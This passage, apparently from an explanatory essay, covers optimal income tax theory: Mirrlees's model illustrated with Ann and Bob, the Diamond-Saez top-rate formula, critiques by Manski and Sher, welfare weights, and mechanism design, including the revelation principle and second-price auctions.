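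With no tax, each of them works half the day, so Ann earns £100 and Bob £50. A planner who could see their abilities and wanted the highest total utility would give them £75 each, and would make Ann work five eighths of the day and Bob only a quarter, because Ann's time produces more. Ann would then be worse off than Bob, with the same spending and less free time.

This plan fails if the planner sees only incomes. It lets anyone who earns £25 spend £75, and Ann can earn £25 in an eighth of the day. Imitating Bob would raise her score from 28.1 to 65.6. Together they would then produce £50 and expect to spend £150.

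To state the problem generally, let n be what a person could produce in a full day. Someone of ability n earns z(n), spends x(n) after taxes and benefits, and works z(n)/n of the day. The planner's aim is to

maximise the sum over everyone of G(u(x(n), z(n)/n)),

where u is the utility function that everyone shares and G can give extra weight to the worse off. People can't spend more in total than they produce, less whatever the government needs. In addition, for any two levels of ability n and m,

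u(x(n), z(n)/n) ≥ u(x(m), z(m)/n).

The right-hand side is the utility that someone of ability n would get by earning the income intended for ability m, so this condition means that nobody gains by imitating someone of a different ability. Stern explains in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* that the planner could reach the ideal if she didn't have to meet this condition. Because she does, she has to trade equality against efficiency. The table shows the best she can do for Ann and Bob if she adds up their utilities.

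| | Ann earns | Ann spends | Ann's score | Bob earns | Bob spends | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | £100 | £100 | 50.0 | £50 | £50 | 25.0 |
| Ability visible | £125 | £75 | 28.1 | £25 | £75 | 56.3 |
| Ability hidden | £107.90 | £92.10 | 42.4 | £35.90 | £51.70 | 33.1 |

When ability is hidden, Ann pays £15.80 to Bob, and she would get the same score by imitating him. Redistribution raises total utility by about half as much as it would if the planner could see their abilities.

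Bob works less than he would if he could keep all of his next pound. In effect, he faces a marginal tax rate (the tax on an extra pound of income) of about 19%. The planner holds his earnings down on purpose. If Bob earns £10 less, he gains a tenth of a day of free time. Ann would gain only a twentieth if she were imitating him, because she earns the same money in half the time. The planner can therefore cut Bob's earnings and spending together so that he is no worse off but his position is less attractive to Ann. The planner can then tax Ann more.

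### Lower taxes than Mirrlees expected

Mirrlees showed that the best marginal rate is never below zero or above 100%. Beyond that, the best rate depends in a complicated way on the spread of abilities and on how people feel about work, so he turned to numerical examples. In one with a realistic spread of abilities, the marginal rate was 26% on low incomes and fell to 16% on high ones. Someone at the 99th percentile of ability spent more than twice as much as someone in the middle, whereas a planner who could see abilities would have given them equal spending. When he gave extra weight to the worse off, the marginal rate rose but never exceeded 39%. Rates reached 60% only when abilities varied far more than seemed realistic.

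Mirrlees admitted that he had expected his analysis "to provide an argument for high tax rates", but he concluded that income tax is a weaker tool for reducing inequality than many people had thought, and that governments should look for other evidence of ability. If the planner could also see that Ann earned her £25 in an eighth of a day, the planner could work out that Ann's full day was worth £200, and the ideal would be possible again. But people can misreport their hours too. Mirrlees also suggested intelligence tests, arguing that people might want high scores for the prestige, but this seems optimistic if a high score meant higher taxes for life.

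Some evidence of ability would be hard to fake but unacceptable as a basis for taxation. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, give the example of a tax on height, which economists have considered because taller people tend to earn more. Nothing in Mirrlees's model counts against taxing two people with the same income differently because one is taller, but most people would think it unfair.

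### The tax rate on the highest incomes

Diamond and Saez drew a very different conclusion about high incomes from the same kind of theory. They give the best marginal rate on the highest incomes as

(1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e).

Here g is the value to society of an extra pound for a rich person, compared with a pound of public money. The response, e, is the percentage by which top incomes rise when the share people keep of an extra pound rises by 1%. The thinness of the top tail, a, is the average income above some high threshold divided by the difference between that average and the threshold. In the United States in 2007, incomes above $400,000 averaged about $1.2 million, so a was 1.2 ÷ (1.2 − 0.4) = 1.5.

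To see where the formula comes from, suppose the government raises the top rate by one percentage point from 42.5%, roughly the combined American rate in 2011. If nobody changed their behaviour, each top earner would pay an extra $8,000 on average, which is 1% of $800,000. But the share they keep falls from 57.5% to 56.5%, a drop of 1.74%. If e is 0.25, their average income falls by 0.43%, or about $5,200. The government loses 42.5% of that, about $2,200, so it still gains about $5,800 per top earner.

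The loss grows as the rate rises, because each dollar that people stop earning would have brought in more tax, and each further point takes a larger fraction of what they keep. At about 73%, the loss also reaches $8,000, so a higher rate would reduce revenue.

This is the best rate if g is zero, which means the planner wants only to raise as much as possible from the rich. Even with logarithmic utility, g is small. The top 1% had an average income about 26 times the median family's, so an extra dollar was worth about 4% as much to them as to the median family. The table shows the best top rate when a is 1.5.

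| Response of income to tax (e) | g = 0 | g = 0.04 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 72% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 56% | 40% |

Someone who accepts a response of 0.25 and thinks 42.5% was the right rate must value an extra dollar for a rich person at about 72 cents of public money.

One reason these rates are so much higher than Mirrlees's is the shape of the top of the distribution. In his main examples, very high abilities were so rare that the best rate would eventually fall to zero as income rises. In reality, people with incomes above any high threshold earn about three times that threshold on average. Mirrlees knew that such a distribution could change the answer, and in one case he put the top rate at 60%.

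The formula also seems to conflict with the example of Ann and Bob, where Ann's marginal rate is zero. A marginal rate raises money from people who earn above the income where it applies, and nobody earns more than Ann. Taxing her next pound would discourage her from working without raising anything. Diamond and Saez consider this result irrelevant to policy because it applies only to the single highest earner. Even at the threshold for the 400 highest-income taxpayers in America, a was 1.67.

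### How much people respond

Diamond and Saez treated 0.25 as a mid-range estimate of e from the research available in 2011. One study they cite estimated e at 0.57 for high earners' taxable income but 0.17 for their income before deductions. Those figures give top rates of 54% and 80%.

The gap between them suggests that high earners were responding partly by claiming more deductions rather than by working less. High earners can also change when they receive income. American executives cashed in large numbers of stock options in 1992, just before a tax rise. Governments can reduce such responses by closing loopholes, so e depends partly on tax law. Diamond and Saez knew of no compelling evidence that top earners substantially reduce their real economic activity when taxes rise. But they found little good evidence about the long run, when high taxes might put people off training for highly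 paid careers.

Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, add another response, which is that people may bargain harder over their pay when they can keep more of it. If an executive's rise comes at the expense of other people in the company, discouraging it doesn't make society poorer. Suppose that e is 0.5, that bargaining accounts for 0.3 of this, and that the money other people gain is worth as much to society as tax revenue. With g at zero, the best rate becomes

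(1 + 0.3a) ÷ (1 + 0.5a),

which is 83% instead of 57%. The planner therefore needs to know why incomes respond to tax as well as how much.

For people on low incomes, the main decision is often whether to work at all. In Mirrlees's model people adjust their hours, which favours giving the most money to those with no earnings and withdrawing it quickly as they earn more. Diamond and Saez argue that when people respond mainly by taking or leaving jobs, the government should give more to low-paid workers than to people without work. America's Earned Income Tax Credit does something like this by topping up low wages.

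Researchers have also searched for good taxes by simulation. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, simulated workers with different skills gather materials, trade and build houses. A simulated planner sets their taxes, and the planner and workers all learn by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than a tax based on Saez's formula. Later versions use language models to choose the workers' actions. Simulations can handle economies too complicated for a formula and can reveal unexpected ways of avoiding tax. But the simulated workers' responses come from preferences that researchers gave them or patterns that a language model learned, so they don't show how real people would respond.

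### One utility function for everyone

Mirrlees assumed that everyone has the same utility function. This assumes an answer to the question of how to compare different people's utility, which economists had argued over since Edgeworth. It also lets the planner treat a low income as a sign of low ability.

Suppose Carol is as able as Ann but puts three times as much weight on free time. With no tax, she works a quarter of the day and earns £50, the same as Bob, who works half the day. An income tax has to treat Carol and Bob alike. Many people would say Bob deserves more help, since Carol could double her income by working as long as he does.

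Adding up utilities doesn't settle the matter. We can describe Carol as caring three times as much as Ann about free time and just as much about money, or as caring just as much as Ann about free time and a third as much about money. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but under the second, an extra pound adds only a third as much to Carol's utility as under the first, so a planner who adds up utilities has less reason to give it to her.

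Manski argues in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that economists don't know enough about people's preferences for work to design a tax this way. Theory alone doesn't determine whether a higher tax makes someone work less, because some people work more to keep up their income. Manski thinks the evidence hasn't settled the question either, so he regards optimal tax theory as exploratory. His objection is strongest against Mirrlees's full schedule, which depends on the whole utility function. Diamond and Saez's formula needs only one measured response, although a response measured when the top rate was near 40% may differ at 73%.

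Manski also objects that, in the model, people care only about their own consumption and leisure. People may also care how equal their society is, or whether the tax system treats similar people alike. Economists usually choose how much weight to give equality themselves, rather than finding out what the population wants. Manski would include these wider preferences in the social welfare function. He acknowledges that some people want more inequality, or want to discriminate against certain groups. A planner who follows his advice must count those preferences or decide which to leave out, as she would when laundering people's preferences about their own lives.

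### Stating the weights openly

In 2016 Saez and Stantcheva proposed that economists state how much an extra pound for each person is worth, without deriving it from a utility function. For example, a planner could give a pound for Bob a weight of 1 and a pound for Carol a weight of 0.2, because Carol could easily earn more. If half of the people who earn £50 are like Bob and half are like Carol, an extra pound at that income has an average weight of 0.6.

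This makes the value judgement visible, so people who disagree about it can see how much difference it makes. Saez and Stantcheva wrote that the weights capture "society's concerns for fairness". Manski replies that this seems to assume an outside authority, perhaps a moral philosopher, who assigns the weights. According to a 2026 article from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, he sees economists more as engineers who find ways to reach goals society has chosen. But society would still need a way to choose those goals, and Arrow's theorem limits the options.

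*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher, 2021) identifies a different problem with the weights, which economists use to judge small changes to a tax. Sher proved that unless the weights have a utilitarian form, these judgements don't form a consistent ranking of whole tax systems. A government could make a series of small changes that each count as an improvement and end up with the tax it started with. This is a serious problem for a planner who wants to find the best tax, but less so for one who only wants to know whether a particular reform is fair.

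### Rules that make honesty pay

The condition that nobody gains by imitating someone else applies far beyond taxes. A planner might collect information through forms, votes, prices or auctions, and people will respond to each in their own interests. According to the revelation principle, whatever she can achieve with such a scheme, she can also achieve by asking people for their private information under a rule that makes answering honestly their best choice. She works out what each person would have done under the original scheme and does it for them, so they have no reason to mislead her.

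The planner can therefore consider only schemes in which people have no reason to lie about their abilities. For example, she could ask Ann and Bob to state their abilities, then assign them the incomes in the last row of the table. To get Ann to tell the truth, the planner has to let her score 42.4 instead of the 28.1 she would get if the planner could see her ability, so Ann gains 14.3 from being able to hide it.

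Sometimes no useful rule can ensure that people never gain by lying. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one option from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options could win, then either someone can sometimes gain by lying, or the same person always gets their favourite of those options. Under the Borda count, for example, people can sometimes gain by lying.

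As with Arrow's theorem, the planner can avoid this problem if the options lie on a single scale. Suppose five people want tax rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the planner chooses the middle one, 30%. The person who wants 40% can't raise the result by asking for 60%, because 30% would still be in the middle.

Payments can also give people a reason to be honest. Suppose a planner has a spare lorry, worth £900 to Ann's workshop, £700 to Bob's and £400 to Carol's. Each submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the lorry but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Ann wins and pays £700. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding more than £900 could change the outcome only by winning her the lorry at a price above what it is worth to her. Bidding less than £900 could change the outcome only by losing her the lorry when she could have bought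 it for less than it is worth to her. The planner can therefore find the workshop that values the lorry most without knowing anything about the three businesses.

However, the workshops could collude. If Bob agrees to bid nothing, Ann pays only £400. Sharing the money equally among the three workshops could also distort the bids, because Bob could raise his bid to £899 and increase his refund from £233 to about £300. And the scheme works only if bidders care about the money they spend, and a Soviet manager with a generous state budget might not.

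Even an auction with honest bids favours people with more money, as markets do. The planner could give poor families more money before the auction, but she would have to work out which of them can't earn more and which have chosen not to, and she can't tell that from their incomes.
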